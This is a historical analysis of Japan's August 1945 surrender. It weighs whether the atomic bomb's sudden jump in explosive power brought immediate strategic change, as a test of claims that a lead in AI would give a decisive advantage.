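# Does a sudden jump in AI capability bring sudden strategic change? The evidence of Japan's surrender in 1945

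## The question, and what happened in August 1945

Japan accepted the Allies' surrender terms in August 1945, eight days after an American atomic bomb destroyed the city of Hiroshima. In those eight days, a second bomb destroyed Nagasaki and the Soviet Union joined the war against Japan. Writers on artificial intelligence (AI) often use the episode as a precedent in which one state made a sudden technical gain and a stubborn enemy gave in almost at once. In *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, a commentary named after the secret American program that built the bomb, Gibbons (2026) blames nuclear analogies for steering AI policy off course. Historians still dispute whether the bombs, the Soviet attack or something else ended the war, so it is not settled what the episode is a precedent for.

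### Two claims about a lead in AI

This report examines the claim that whoever first gets a much stronger AI than anyone else immediately gains a decisive advantage. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, makes a strong version of this claim in *Situational Awareness* (2024). He argues that a lead of one to three years in superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability in practically every field, could bring a military edge as decisive as the one the American-led coalition had over Iraq in 1991. If AI systems speed up AI research enough, he thinks a lead of only months might be sufficient, even against a rival with nuclear weapons. His closest comparison is the arrival of the atomic bomb. Mitre (2025) gave a more cautious version in testimony to a US Senate subcommittee, *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*. The first problem it lists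 is that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people across a wide range of tasks, might suddenly produce a "decisive wonder weapon".

The rival claim is that institutions, diplomacy and slow decisions spread the effect over years. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AGI is not a milestone* (2025) that economies take decades to absorb a general-purpose technology, and that AI know-how crosses borders too quickly for any country to keep a long lead. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, focuses on power between states. It argues that a country with AGI would still have to apply it to particular tasks, at a lower cost than the alternatives, before it gained wealth or influence, and that its attempts to do so might sometimes fail.

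The two camps largely agree about 1945, even though they disagree about AI. Narayanan and Kapoor call nuclear weapons an "anti-analogy" for AGI because they believe the bomb had an immediate impact, helping to end the war quickly and bringing in a new world order. If the bomb worked more slowly or did less in 1945 than both sides suppose, it would no longer serve as a precedent for one side or a contrast for the other, but that would not show that either side is wrong about AI.

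A wrong answer to this question could do harm well before anyone builds AGI. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, warn that merely expecting the first mover to gain an overwhelming and lasting advantage can drive an all-out race, with serious risks to the United States. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) also calls such a race profoundly dangerous, but leaves open whether superintelligence would come fast enough to let its owner dominate or slowly enough for other states to adapt.

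### Terms

A *capability jump* is a gain in what a technology can do that is far larger than its past trend would predict for that date. A *strategic change* is a change in what states can make one another do, and it shows up in surrenders, concessions, alliances or control of territory. The question is whether a capability jump brings strategic change, and how soon.

*Decisive strategic advantage* is a much stronger notion. The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced it in *Superintelligence*, and Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), a reading guide to the relevant chapter, gives the definition as "a level of technological and other advantages sufficient for complete world domination". *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) instead defines it as a state's ability to secure the outcomes it prefers across all levers of power, and to hold that position indefinitely. A power able to conquer the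 world this year might not meet that definition, because its advantage might not last. This report uses Bostrom's meaning unless otherwise stated.

The three need not occur together. Grace points out that AI systems could together outproduce the rest of humanity without anyone holding a decisive strategic advantage, because different parties might control different copies. A strategic change can also be enormous and still fall well short of world domination. Japan's surrender was clearly a strategic change, but it does not show that the United States could have dictated terms to the Soviet Union that same month. The years of American nuclear monopoly that followed are better evidence on that question.

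Japan's surrender was also a case of *coercion*, which is getting an opponent to act by threat or limited force, without conquering it. No Allied army had landed on Japan's four main islands when the government accepted terms. Coercion can work by *punishment*, which means hurting the opponent's population until its leaders give way, or by *denial*, which means making their military plan unworkable, though a single weapon may do both.

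### From a working device to a political result

At least five things have to happen before a new capability produces a political result, and each can add a *lag*, the time between one step and the next.

1. **A working device.** The Manhattan Project tested its first bomb in the New Mexico desert on 16 July 1945, in the explosion known as Trinity.
2. **A usable stock.** One device proves a principle, but a campaign needs more, along with the means to deliver them. According to Burr (2005), in *The Atomic Bomb and the End of World War II*, a collection of American and Japanese documents, the project's head, General Leslie Groves, reported on 30 July that the parts of one bomb had reached the Pacific island of Tinian and that parts of a second were leaving San Francisco. Groves expected more than ten bombs by the end of November.
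3. **Recognition.** The opponent has to learn that the weapon exists, what it does and roughly how many there are. After Hiroshima the Japanese army wanted to put off any decision until it knew what had happened there.
4. **A decision.** Somebody with the authority to give way has to do so. Japan's cabinet could decide only unanimously.
5. **Carrying out the decision.** Orders have to reach people who may not want to obey them. Truman Library Institute's *WWII 80* describes how officials on both sides, once Japan had accepted terms, worried about persuading proud troops to lay down their arms.

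The owner of the weapon controls the first two steps. The third and fourth take place largely in the opponent's offices, and the fifth depends on the opponent's subordinates. This is one reason even a spectacular weapon may not give its owner control over the timetable. Perry World House's *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence* similarly argues that AI "wonder weapons" would change war dramatically, but that states would still face several constraints on turning military strength into the political outcomes they want.

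A government can also start on a later step before finishing an earlier one, so the lags don't simply add up. American commanders chose Tinian as the bombers' base in February 1945, and officers and scientists began discussing target cities in late April, before anyone knew that the bomb would work. That preparation helps to explain why only 21 days separated Trinity from Hiroshima. Japan accepted the surrender terms eight days after Hiroshima and formally signed 19 days later, 48 days after Trinity. These intervals can't show what caused the surrender, because the Soviet Union attacked during the eight days between Hiroshima and Japan's acceptance.

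Leaders can even react to a new capability before it exists. In the collection *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), the political scientist Karl Mueller stresses that stability depends on what leaders believe about a technology, whatever its real state. A government might attack first because it feared a rival was about to gain the power to disarm it, even if no such power existed. The strategic change would then come before the capability jump, or without one.

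For AI, the device is a trained model, and the stock is the computing power to run many copies, together with the weapons or industries built around them. Recognition may be harder than it was in 1945. Narayanan and Kapoor observe that nobody can doubt an explosion, but no clear threshold marks the arrival of AGI.

### Japan in July 1945

By the summer of 1945 Japan had largely lost the war. Scott (2026), in *We Must Remember Nagasaki*, an opinion article by a historian of the Pacific war, lists the damage. The navy had been sunk, and crews were converting what remained of the air force into suicide planes. American firebombs had reduced 64 cities to rubble, and a submarine blockade was cutting off food, fuel and raw materials. Yet Japan still had about five million men under arms. Allied intelligence reached a similar assessment in early July. Its estimate, which Burr reproduces, described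 the economy and society as under "tremendous strain" and the army as still the country's greatest military asset.

Defeat and surrender are different, and only a few people could decide to surrender. The Supreme War Council, sometimes called the Big Six, directed the war. Its members were the prime minister, Kantaro Suzuki; the foreign minister, Shigenori Togo; the army minister, Korechika Anami; the navy minister, Mitsumasa Yonai; and the army and navy chiefs of staff, Yoshijiro Umezu and Soemu Toyoda. Togo and Yonai led what historians usually call the peace faction. Anami, Umezu and Toyoda were the hard-liners. Suzuki is harder to place, because he talked of fighting on as late as 8 August but was quietly working with the peace faction within the week.

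Wilson (2007) points out in *The Winning Weapon?* that "peace faction" is a misleading name. Nearly all of Japan's leaders wanted to end the war. They disagreed about how to get better terms than plain surrender, and about which terms were essential. The Allied estimate of July held that the army would accept a surrender only if its leaders believed that this would not discredit the warrior tradition and would allow a Japanese military to rise again one day. The historian Richard Frank comments that no Allied policymaker could have agreed to that.

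Emperor Hirohito stood above the council and the cabinet. Although he was sovereign in theory, in practice he approved whatever consensus his ministers reached, and a personal intervention was, in Scott's words, "virtually unprecedented in modern Japanese history". In 1944, however, Yonai put Rear Admiral Sokichi Takagi on sick leave so that he could secretly look for a way out of the war, and the circle of officials and academics around Takagi concluded that the emperor would eventually have to impose a decision on the military and the government. Hirohito himself may have been slow to seek peace. His biographer Herbert Bix argues that for months he, like the generals, believed that one more victory would improve the terms.

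They all agreed on only one condition, the survival of the *kokutai*. The word means "national polity", and in practice it referred to the position of the emperor and the imperial house. Japan's leaders disagreed about how much it covered. Togo understood it narrowly, as the emperor and his household, which a constitutional monarchy could have preserved. Kiichiro Hiranuma, an elder statesman and extreme nationalist, understood it to include the sacred authority of a living god, which no law could limit. The Allies could conceivably have accepted Togo's version, but they could hardly have accepted Hiranuma's and still run an occupation.

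### Two hopes of better terms

Togo's faction put its hope in the Soviet Union. Japan and the Soviet Union had signed a neutrality pact in 1941 that was not due to expire until April 1946, and Japanese leaders judged that only the Soviets had the standing to mediate between Japan and the United States. Wilson thinks the plan was less foolish than many historians have suggested. The Soviets had their own reasons to limit American influence in Asia, and Japan was ready to offer them a good deal of territory. But the Japanese did not know that Joseph Stalin had already promised his allies to join the war against them.

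In July Togo instructed Naotake Sato, the ambassador in Moscow, to report the emperor's wish to end the war and to propose Prince Konoye as a special envoy. American code-breakers were reading the cables. In those Burr collects, Sato repeatedly told Tokyo that it had nothing definite to offer. He advised accepting unconditional surrender with one exception, the preservation of the imperial house. Togo refused. On 2 August, when the first bomb was already on Tinian, Togo was still explaining that it was difficult to settle concrete peace terms "all at once".

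The hard-liners put their hopes in a battle. Under Ketsu-Go, the plan for defending the home islands, the army would inflict such losses on an American invasion that Washington would offer better terms. The Japanese correctly expected the landing on the southern island of Kyushu, which American plans set for 1 November, and steadily moved forces there. The plan also targeted a real weakness, since American planners wrote repeatedly of their worry about casualties. By early August, according to Frank and the historian Barton Bernstein, intercepted evidence of the buildup had so alarmed American planners that they were reconsidering the invasion.

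Both hopes had a model in the war of 1904–05 against Russia, when Japan fought a series of bloody land campaigns, won a crushing naval victory at Tsushima, and then obtained a settlement through the mediation of US President Theodore Roosevelt. But each hope depended on another country's choice. Mediation required the Soviet Union to stay neutral, and Ketsu-Go required the United States to invade. Wilson gives both a low chance of success but adds that this hardly matters for understanding the decision, because Japan's leaders believed they had no other options.

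### The Potsdam Declaration

On 26 July the United States, Britain and China issued the Potsdam Declaration. It demanded the unconditional surrender of all Japanese armed forces and threatened "prompt and utter destruction" if Japan refused.

American officials had argued for weeks over what to offer about the emperor. Joseph Grew, a former ambassador to Japan, warned President Harry Truman that silence would prolong the war. Assistant Secretary of War John McCloy reported that those who knew Japan best thought it very unlikely to accept the terms without a promise to keep the emperor. Others disliked anything that looked like a bargain, or feared that softer language would encourage Tokyo to haggle. A draft that reached Truman included the promise. Secretary of State James Byrnes was inclined to remove it, a former secretary, Cordell Hull, encouraged him to do so, and the final text left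 it out. Secretary of War Henry Stimson got only Truman's word that diplomats could convey such an assurance later.

Stalin's name was also missing, because Truman and Winston Churchill had not asked him to sign. The omission made Tokyo wonder where the Soviets stood, and Togo told Sato to find out. Suzuki apparently told reporters that the government could only *mokusatsu* the declaration, a word Burr translates as "ignore". Togo's private message to Sato was milder, saying that the government was studying the text carefully.

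### Chronology, 26 July to 2 September 1945

- **26 July.** The United States, Britain and China issue the Potsdam Declaration.
- **28 July.** Suzuki tells the press that Japan will ignore it.
- **30 July.** American intelligence circulates a cable in which Sato reports that he cannot get a meeting with the Soviet foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov.
- **2 August.** Togo tells Sato to keep trying.
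- **3–4 August.** Bad weather delays the first atomic mission.
- **6 August.** An American bomber drops a uranium bomb on Hiroshima, killing at least 70,000 people immediately.
- **7–8 August.** Togo urges the cabinet to accept the Potsdam terms and fails to persuade it. Hirohito tells Togo that an early end to the war is the top priority. Togo and Suzuki agree that the Supreme War Council should meet the next day.
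- **8 August.** The Soviet Union declares war on Japan.
- **9 August.** Soviet forces invade Manchuria in the early hours. The Supreme War Council meets. An American bomber drops a plutonium bomb on Nagasaki, killing at least 39,000 people immediately. Late in the evening the leaders gather before the emperor in the palace bomb shelter.
- **10 August.** Hirohito backs acceptance of the Potsdam terms on one condition, that they leave his prerogatives as sovereign intact. Japan sends the offer. Truman orders a halt to atomic bombing.
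- **11 August.** The United States sends its reply, the Byrnes note, which places the emperor's authority under an Allied supreme commander.
- **12 August.** Umezu and Toyoda urge the emperor to reject the note.
- **13 August.** The cabinet again fails to agree.
- **14 August.** Hirohito asks the leadership to accept the note, and Japan does so. That night army officers try to seize the palace and the recording of his surrender announcement. They fail.
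- **15 August.** Anami kills himself. Japanese radio carries the emperor's announcement, in which the word "surrender" does not occur.
- **2 September.** Japanese representatives sign the surrender documents aboard the battleship USS *Missouri* in Tokyo harbor.

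## Measurements: how large a jump the atomic bomb was

The Hiroshima bomb released thousands of times more energy for its weight than any earlier explosive. But it was not clearly cheaper than the equivalent amount of TNT, and conventional bombing had done worse physical damage to several Japanese cities in the weeks before. The size of the capability jump therefore depends on the measure, and it may have been modest on the measures that mattered to Japan's leaders.

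### Explosive power per kilogram

The best-known figure comes from AI Impacts, a research group that studies past technologies for clues about how suddenly AI might advance. It gives the size of a jump in years of progress at the earlier rate. *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* describes how the group calculates this. The researchers choose a measure, work out how fast it had been improving, and calculate how long it would have taken to reach the new level at that rate. Then they subtract the time that actually passed. Suppose a measure stood at 600 units five years ago and had been rising by two units a year, and a new device reaches 800. The 200-unit increase would have taken 100 years at the old rate but took five, so the jump is 95 years.

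The researchers judge by eye whether earlier progress was linear or exponential and how far back the relevant trend goes. They call a jump "robust" only if the earlier data formed a clear enough trend for the new point to break.

An explosive's relative effectiveness factor is the number of pounds of TNT needed to match the explosion of one pound of the material. Early chemical explosives all have a factor of around one to three. According to the National Security Archive, Little Boy, the uranium bomb that destroyed Hiroshima, weighed about 9,000 pounds and exploded with the force of about 15,000 tons of high explosive. Each pound of the bomb therefore had the explosive force of more than 3,000 pounds of TNT. AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* treats earlier progress as exponential and estimates that Fat Man, the plutonium bomb that destroyed Nagasaki,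 was a jump equal to about 7,000 years of progress at the earlier rate.

The exact number matters little. It falls to somewhat over 3,000 years if the trend is linear, or if it is exponential and leaves out the early gunpowder figure. The calculation also slightly understates the jump, because it counts the whole weight of the atomic bomb but only the explosive material in chemical weapons. Either way, the history of explosives gave no reason to expect such a device in 1945.

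The political effects to expect from a jump of this size are less clear. Jumps are measured in years of progress at the earlier rate, so any gain looks large if earlier progress was slow. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) uses the same method to rate the Eiffel Tower as a jump of about 10,000 years in the height of the tallest structure ever built, yet no government made concessions to France because of it. The unit measures how far a gain departed from its past trend, not how much the gain was worth. Such jumps are also uncommon. Across 38 trends, many of which AI Impacts chose because they looked likely to contain one, only ten events produced a robust jump of more than a century.

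Grace (2015), in *What's up with nuclear weapons?*, offers a physical explanation for the size of the jump. Nuclear reactions typically release about a hundred thousand times more energy than chemical reactions for the same mass. In her table, even the poorest nuclear source holds more than a thousand times as much energy by mass as the richest chemical one. That alone would not rule out a weak first bomb. For example, the first jet-propelled cars to beat piston-engined ones were only a little faster, even though jets could eventually go much faster. But a nuclear chain reaction needs a critical mass of material to start, so Grace thinks that bombs only slightly better than TNT were never a possible first step.

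A reader objected that weak nuclear weapons do exist. A bomb made from impure plutonium can "fizzle" with a force below one kiloton (a thousand tons of TNT), and the United States later built the Davy Crockett, with a force of about ten tons. Another reader answered that the Davy Crockett looks much more like other nuclear weapons after adjusting for its small size, and asked whether a weak bomb would have been any easier to build in the 1940s. If it wouldn't have been, Grace's explanation, which she calls a guess, still holds in a slightly weaker form.

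### Cost

A military that wants to destroy things cheaply has no special reason to care about energy per kilogram. Grace (2015), in *Were nuclear weapons cost-effective explosives?*, suggests energy per dollar as a better measure of progress. The jump more or less disappears on that measure. AI Impacts' estimates, in 2014 dollars, are as follows.

| Explosive | Cost per ton of TNT equivalent |
|---|---|
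| Ammonium nitrate, 1920 | $5,600 |
| TNT, 1920 | $10,500 |
| Early atomic bomb, cost of making one more | $16,800 |
| Early atomic bomb, including development | $111,000 |

These numbers rest on weak evidence. The third row comes from an anecdote in which the pilot of the Nagasaki mission, asked by an admiral just before take-off what the bomb had cost, answered about $25 million. The fourth divides the cost of the Manhattan Project, roughly $20 billion in 2014 money, by the total explosive force of the nine bombs that the United States had built by the end of its 1946 tests. The figures for chemical explosives cover only the explosive, so a finished conventional bomb cost more than the table shows. AI Impacts concludes only that it is unclear whether the atomic bomb was any improvement per dollar. The group can't express the change in years because it lacks a long series of earlier prices.

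Grace suspects that the two measures differ because people search hard for improvements in whatever they care about most, so progress on those measures tends to come in small steps. She would expect still smoother progress on better measures, such as destruction per dollar or the effect on the chance of winning the war. But she grants that nuclear weapons might be an exception because one plane could carry an atomic bomb, whereas an equivalent load of small bombs needed a fleet, and the planes and crews appear to have cost far more than the bombs.

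*The abruptness of nuclear weapons*, a short post by the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano, compares the atomic bomb with firebombing by cost per death. The estimate is rough, and Christiano asked readers to correct it. He took a figure of £5,000 per death for firebombing from a thesis, tentatively converted it to $10,000, and assumed about 100,000 deaths for each atomic bomb. On those figures, firebombing would have cost about $2 billion to kill as many people as two atomic bombs. Wilson gives the same figure for the cost of developing the bomb. Christiano therefore estimates that the two methods cost about the same per death during the war, even with the bomb's whole development cost included. He thinks the atomic bomb was about ten times cheaper by 1950, when there were more than a hundred in stock.

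This estimate could easily be off by a factor of two. For instance, if the thesis used wartime pounds, which were worth about four dollars each, firebombing would look twice as expensive. Even so, the estimate suggests that the atomic bomb's cost advantage came with mass production, some years after its advantage in explosive power.

One commenter on the post thought dollars and tons of TNT were the wrong units because they don't distinguish a long bombing campaign from a single mission. He proposed measuring the time needed to destroy each target. Applying that measure to 1945 requires knowing what American bombers could already do.

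### The bombing campaign before Hiroshima

American bombers had been destroying Japanese cities since March 1945, months before the atomic bomb. On the night of 9 March, B-29s attacked Tokyo from low altitude with incendiary bombs. According to the United States Strategic Bombing Survey, the official American study of the air war, they dropped 1,667 tons and burned about 15 square miles of the city's most crowded districts. Within ten days, raids on Tokyo, Nagoya, Osaka and Kobe had burned 31 square miles, and American losses were 22 aircraft. The monthly tonnage of bombs dropped on Japan rose from 13,800 in March to 42,700 in July.

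Wilson uses the scale of this campaign to question whether Japanese leaders would have seen Hiroshima as something new. American bombers attacked 66 other cities that spring and summer, including 25 in the three weeks before Hiroshima. Eight of those 25 suffered greater damage than Hiroshima, although none had as many casualties. The planners were running short of large targets and had begun bombing towns of 30,000 people.

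Wilson also says that the campaign killed more than 330,000 civilians, wounded 472,000 and left over eight million homeless. This death toll seems to include the atomic bombs, because the United States Strategic Bombing Survey also gives about 330,000 dead, and its figures explicitly include Hiroshima and Nagasaki. The two atomic bombs killed at least 109,000 people immediately, which leaves at most about 220,000 deaths for all the other raids. A large share of those deaths were in Tokyo. Later raids often destroyed huge numbers of buildings but killed comparatively few people. One attack on Yokohama, a city of 900,000, destroyed 47 percent of the city in less than an hour and killed fewer than 5,000 people.

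### Hiroshima in units of ordinary raids

A B-29 flying from the Mariana Islands could carry 8,000 to 10,000 pounds of bombs, depending on distance and weather. Wilson estimates that a typical raid by 500 B-29s delivered 4 to 5 kilotons, and that the 16-kiloton Hiroshima bomb was therefore only three to four times as powerful.

Wilson's arithmetic gives a raid twice the tonnage it should, as though a ton were 1,000 pounds. Five hundred bombers with 8,000 pounds each carry four million pounds. At 2,000 pounds to the ton, that is 2,000 tons, or 2 kilotons. With 10,000 pounds each, they carry 2.5 kilotons. On his assumptions, the Hiroshima bomb equaled about six to eight large raids.

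His assumption about the load may be slightly off in the other direction. By the Survey's count, 1,595 flights delivered 9,373 tons in the ten days from 9 March, or about 5.9 tons each. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *How Bombers Defeated Japan* puts the load at six tons once crews began flying lower with fewer guns. Five hundred bombers with that load would deliver about 3 kilotons, and the Hiroshima bomb would equal five or six such raids. But few raids were that large, and the first great attack on Tokyo delivered only about a tenth of the Hiroshima bomb's tonnage.

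That attack also burned far more ground than the Hiroshima bomb could have, so tonnage is a poor measure of destruction. An incendiary bomb's weight is not its explosive force, and most of the damage comes from the fires it starts. Wilson adds that a single explosion wastes much of its force at the center, while thousands of small bombs spread theirs more evenly. So although the corrected calculation roughly doubles the gap he describes, it does not refute his argument, which depends mainly on how much of each city was left standing.

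### Warning time and death rates

The historian Wellerstein (2014), in *Tokyo vs. Hiroshima*, accepts that the atomic attacks continued an existing policy of burning cities, but disagrees that they were just a quicker way of doing it. A firebombing raid brought hundreds of aircraft over a city for several hours. People could hear them coming, the authorities could sound alarms and send up fighters, and at least some residents could reach shelter or leave. An atomic attack consisted of a weather plane followed by two or three B-29s. This looked exactly like the frequent reconnaissance flights over Japanese cities, so the flash and blast came with almost no warning.

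The atomic bombs accordingly had higher death rates than the March raid on Tokyo. That raid killed between 80,000 and more than 100,000 people, at least as many as the bomb on Nagasaki and perhaps as many as the one on Hiroshima. But about 1.5 million people lived in the districts under attack, so at most 7 percent of them died. Wellerstein puts the rate at 26 to 46 percent of the whole population in Hiroshima, and at 15 to 30 percent in Nagasaki. The ranges are wide because the number of deaths is disputed.

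To separate the effect of the weapon from that of the city, Wellerstein estimated what the Hiroshima bomb would have done to Tokyo. He applied the death rates at each distance from the Hiroshima explosion to a 1940 map of Tokyo's population. The bomb would have killed 213,000 to 344,000 people if dropped over Honjo, roughly the center of the March raid, and 267,000 to 381,000 if dropped one kilometer to the northwest, over the denser Asakusa district. It would have destroyed about 5 square miles, compared with the 15 that burned in March. The atomic bomb thus created a much higher risk of death than firebombing did, but over a smaller area.

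Part of the difference came from surprise and might have shrunk with repeated attacks. Wilson notes that American aircraft sometimes dropped leaflets naming the cities to be bombed next, which reduced deaths in some of the later fire raids. People in Hiroshima had no reason to take shelter from three planes. Better civil defense could not have saved the buildings, but Wellerstein thinks it could have saved some lives, since the type of shelter made a real difference even close to the explosion.

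### One aircraft in place of hundreds

On the commenter's measure, time per target, the jump was large and immediate. Wellerstein's estimate of 5 square miles destroyed can be roughly converted into aircraft. The first Tokyo raid used more than 330 bombers to burn 15 square miles, or about 110 bombers for every 5 square miles. Over the whole ten days in March, 1,595 flights burned 31 square miles, or nearly 260 flights for every 5. A comparison by tonnage would give thousands of aircraft, but area destroyed is the fairer measure. A single bomber with a few companions could now do what had recently taken one or two hundred, and a commander with several bombs could have done it to several cities in one morning.

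Clouds could stop an atomic mission, because crews had orders to aim by sight. Radar could put the bomb miles off, and a bomb of this size might only graze the target if it missed by several miles. *Did the U.S. plan to drop more than two atomic bombs* (Wellerstein, 2020) recounts that on 9 August the crew spent 45 minutes looking for Kokura through cloud or smoke before they gave up and flew to Nagasaki. Firebombers, by contrast, could attack at night and in bad weather. Another commenter on Christiano's post doubted that slow planes carrying such heavy bombs would have got through a determined defense. Japan could no longer mount one in 1945, though other countries could.

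### How many bombs, and when

The atomic bomb made one aircraft far more destructive, but the number of bombs limited how much power the United States gained. By July 1945, Wellerstein writes, the Manhattan Project had produced enough fuel for three complete bombs, with almost enough plutonium for a fourth. The Trinity test used one of the three, leaving Little Boy and Fat Man for August.

Even the people in charge did not know exactly how powerful the bombs would be or when they would be ready. On 24 July Groves (1945), in *Plan of Operations*, expected Little Boy to be ready between 1 and 10 August and to explode with the force of 10,000 to 30,000 tons of TNT. A telegram that reached Stimson at Potsdam the same day, reproduced in Wellerstein's *The Most Awful Responsibility*, gave dates of about 6 August for the first bomb "of tested type" and about 24 August for the second. It covered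 only the plutonium design and left out Little Boy, which used a different, untested mechanism. Truman saw the telegram, but Wellerstein thinks it is unclear whether he understood that two bombs would fall in quick succession, followed by a pause of at least a week.

Groves's forecast of more than ten bombs by the end of November comes from the report of 30 July, which went to the army's chief of staff, George Marshall. The text, which Dannen (2015), in *Bomb Production Schedule, July 30, 1945*, transcribes, breaks the output down by month after the first three bombs:

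- **September:** three or four bombs
- **October:** three or four
- **November:** at least five
- **December:** seven, with a marked increase in early 1946

One of the September bombs and one of the October bombs would use uranium and have about two-thirds of the effect of the Trinity device. Groves also warned that producing plutonium faster created more of an unwanted isotope, which could set a bomb off too early and weaken it, though the explosion would still be equivalent to thousands of tons of TNT. A design that combined uranium and plutonium would have yielded slightly more bombs by mid-October. Groves had put it off because the change could lose ten days of production and he wanted to see the effect of the existing bombs first.

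This output was substantial but not yet overwhelming compared with the conventional campaign. At about 20 kilotons per full-strength bomb, September's production would have totaled between 50 and 75 kilotons. The air force planned to be dropping 115,000 tons of ordinary bombs a month by then. On this crude count, the atomic program would not have overtaken the ordinary bombers until around December, with seven bombs, or about 140 kilotons. The explosive power of a single bomb jumped immediately, but the total force available to the United States would have taken months to change on the same scale.

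A third bomb was almost ready. In a memorandum dated 10 August, Groves (1945) told Marshall that the project had gained four days in manufacture. The last components would leave New Mexico on 12 or 13 August, and the bomb should be ready for the first suitable weather after 17 or 18 August, about a week earlier than planned. Airminded's *The third atomic bomb* gives 19 August, while Wellerstein (2012), in *The Third Shot and Beyond (1945)*, gives 23 August, which fits the original schedule better than the revised one. The remaining obstacle was authorization. Marshall wrote on the memorandum that nobody was to release the bomb over Japan without the president's express authority, and Groves told the laboratory not to ship the plutonium core. On 13 August the core was still in New Mexico, ready to ship.

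That day General John Hull, who was helping to plan the invasion, telephoned one of Groves's assistants, Colonel L. E. Seeman, to ask about further bombs. In the transcript Wellerstein published, Seeman estimates about three bombs a month and a possible total of seven by 31 October, the low end of Groves's forecast two weeks earlier. Hull wondered whether to drop each bomb as it arrived or save them and use several in a short period. He thought the first two had already had their full effect on morale, and that the Japanese would decide within ten days, before another could influence them. So he leaned toward keeping the rest for the invasion, to destroy troops and road junctions behind the beaches a few days before the landing. Seeman worried about duds and about how close American soldiers could safely be.

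Hull had another reason to look beyond the cities, since few large ones were left to bomb. In a comment under Wellerstein's post, Wilson counted nine cities with more than 100,000 people that had escaped bombing. Three were on the northern island of Hokkaido, out of range from Tinian, and Stimson had ruled out Kyoto, which left five.

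## Records: how the Japanese government decided

On 13 August General Hull guessed that the Japanese would decide within ten days. They decided the next morning, just over eight days after the bomb fell on Hiroshima. The Supreme War Council did not meet for the first three of those days. The council and the cabinet then argued for five more, and the emperor had to intervene twice before the government agreed to surrender.

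Few documents show what Japan's leaders were thinking in those days. In *Tsuyoshi Hasegawa vs. Sadao Asada*, an exchange of letters between the two historians about how to read them, Asada points out that the government systematically destroyed its records before the American occupation began. Some diaries and telegrams survive. Most of the other evidence comes from memoirs and from statements that former officials gave to American interrogators, many as late as 1949.

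Sadao Asada and Richard Frank think the atomic bomb did most to bring about the surrender, while Tsuyoshi Hasegawa thinks the Soviet attack did. All three often rely on the same few documents. Frank trusts evidence from the time far more than later recollections. Hasegawa agrees with that principle but complains that Frank applies it unevenly.

### First reports, and how many bombs there were

Reports of enormous damage at Hiroshima reached Tokyo on 6 August. Frank writes in *What Were the Japanese Thinking?* (2026), an essay for American Heritage magazine, that the full scale became clear only the next morning, when Tokyo received a message that a single bomb had destroyed the whole city in an instant. Radio monitors also picked up President Truman's announcement that the bomb was atomic. The army would not accept this claim without an investigation.

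Admiral Toyoda, the navy's chief of staff, had a different reason for holding out. According to Frank, in *Ending the Asia-Pacific War*, Toyoda argued that the Americans could have only a limited amount of radioactive material, and therefore not many bombs. He also argued that further bombs might be less powerful, or that international pressure might stop the Americans from using them. Japan had not built a bomb, but its leaders had learned from their own atomic program how hard it was to make the fuel. Frank concludes that one demonstration explosion would probably not have convinced them that the United States had an arsenal.

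Toyoda was roughly right about the numbers, since the Americans had only one more bomb on hand.

But the evidence for what Toyoda thought is a statement he gave on 29 August 1949. In it he also said that the Soviet attack did more than the atomic bombs to hasten the surrender, a conclusion Hasegawa (2007) quotes in *The Atomic Bombs and the Soviet Invasion*. Frank uses the part about the bombs, although he has questioned Toyoda's testimony about the Soviets because it came years after the event. The same objection applies to the testimony about the bombs, which Toyoda also gave four years later.

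### The cabinet of 7 August and telegram 993

The cabinet discussed Hiroshima on the afternoon of 7 August, about 30 hours after the explosion. In the usual account, Foreign Minister Togo urged his colleagues to accept the Potsdam terms and the army blocked him. Until then Togo had wanted to try Soviet mediation first, so if this account is right, the bomb changed his policy within a day.

The evidence for this claim is weaker than the claim's frequent repetition suggests. Frank took the story from an article by Asada, who took it from the *Shusen shiroku*, the Foreign Ministry's collection of documents on the end of the war. Hasegawa replies that the claim appears only in the editor's commentary, and that none of the documents in that chapter supports it. Togo described the meeting in notes from September 1945 and in his memoirs, published in 1952, without mentioning any such proposal. Asada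 answers that the editor, Ken Kurihara, was an outstanding archivist who "presumably had access" to Togo.

One participant, the cabinet secretary Hisatsune Sakomizu, did say under interrogation after the war that Togo made the proposal. When an interviewer put this version to Togo, he said only that he had reported the American broadcasts, which threatened more atomic bombs unless Japan made peace, and that the army had played the bomb down. Sakomizu's 1964 memoir is vaguer, mentioning "an argument" for accepting the Potsdam terms without naming who made it. Sakomizu also recalls there that the cabinet agreed to protest through the Red Cross and the Swiss that the bomb broke the international ban on poison gas. Togo may well have hinted at surrender, but these sources do not establish that he formally proposed it.

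At 3:40 that afternoon Togo sent telegram 993 to Ambassador Sato in Moscow. He wrote that the situation was becoming more and more pressing and that Sato must obtain the Soviet reply immediately. The telegram's exact time is known, and Togo wrote it to get Sato to act, not to explain himself to a court or to historians. Hasegawa infers from it that Hiroshima had not changed Japan's policy of seeking Soviet mediation and postponing any judgment on the Potsdam terms.

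The telegram shows that Togo was still working through Moscow, but not what terms he would have accepted there. In a postwar interview, Togo said he had recommended the Potsdam terms to the emperor on 8 August. The interviewer suggested that the war would have ended on those terms whether Japan went through Moscow or approached the Allies directly. Togo agreed, though Hasegawa thinks without conviction.

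### What the emperor said on 7 and 8 August

Emperor Hirohito's closest adviser was Koichi Kido, the Lord Keeper of the Privy Seal. An American account (Naval History and Heritage Command, 1946) describes the holder of that office as the custodian of the emperor's political powers. Kido saw Hirohito for 35 minutes on 7 August. He wrote in his diary that the emperor gave his view of the situation and asked questions, but he did not record the view or the questions. Years later, Kido said Hirohito had told him at that meeting that they must bow to the inevitable and end the war quickly, whatever happened to the emperor's own safety.

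Asada treats this as proof that Hirohito was from then on Japan's foremost advocate of peace. Hasegawa distrusts it, because Kido worked hard after the war to present the emperor as the man who had saved his people. Frank also doubts that Hirohito advocated peace so consistently. The diary confirms that a long conversation took place, but Kido's later account is the only evidence of what the emperor said in it.

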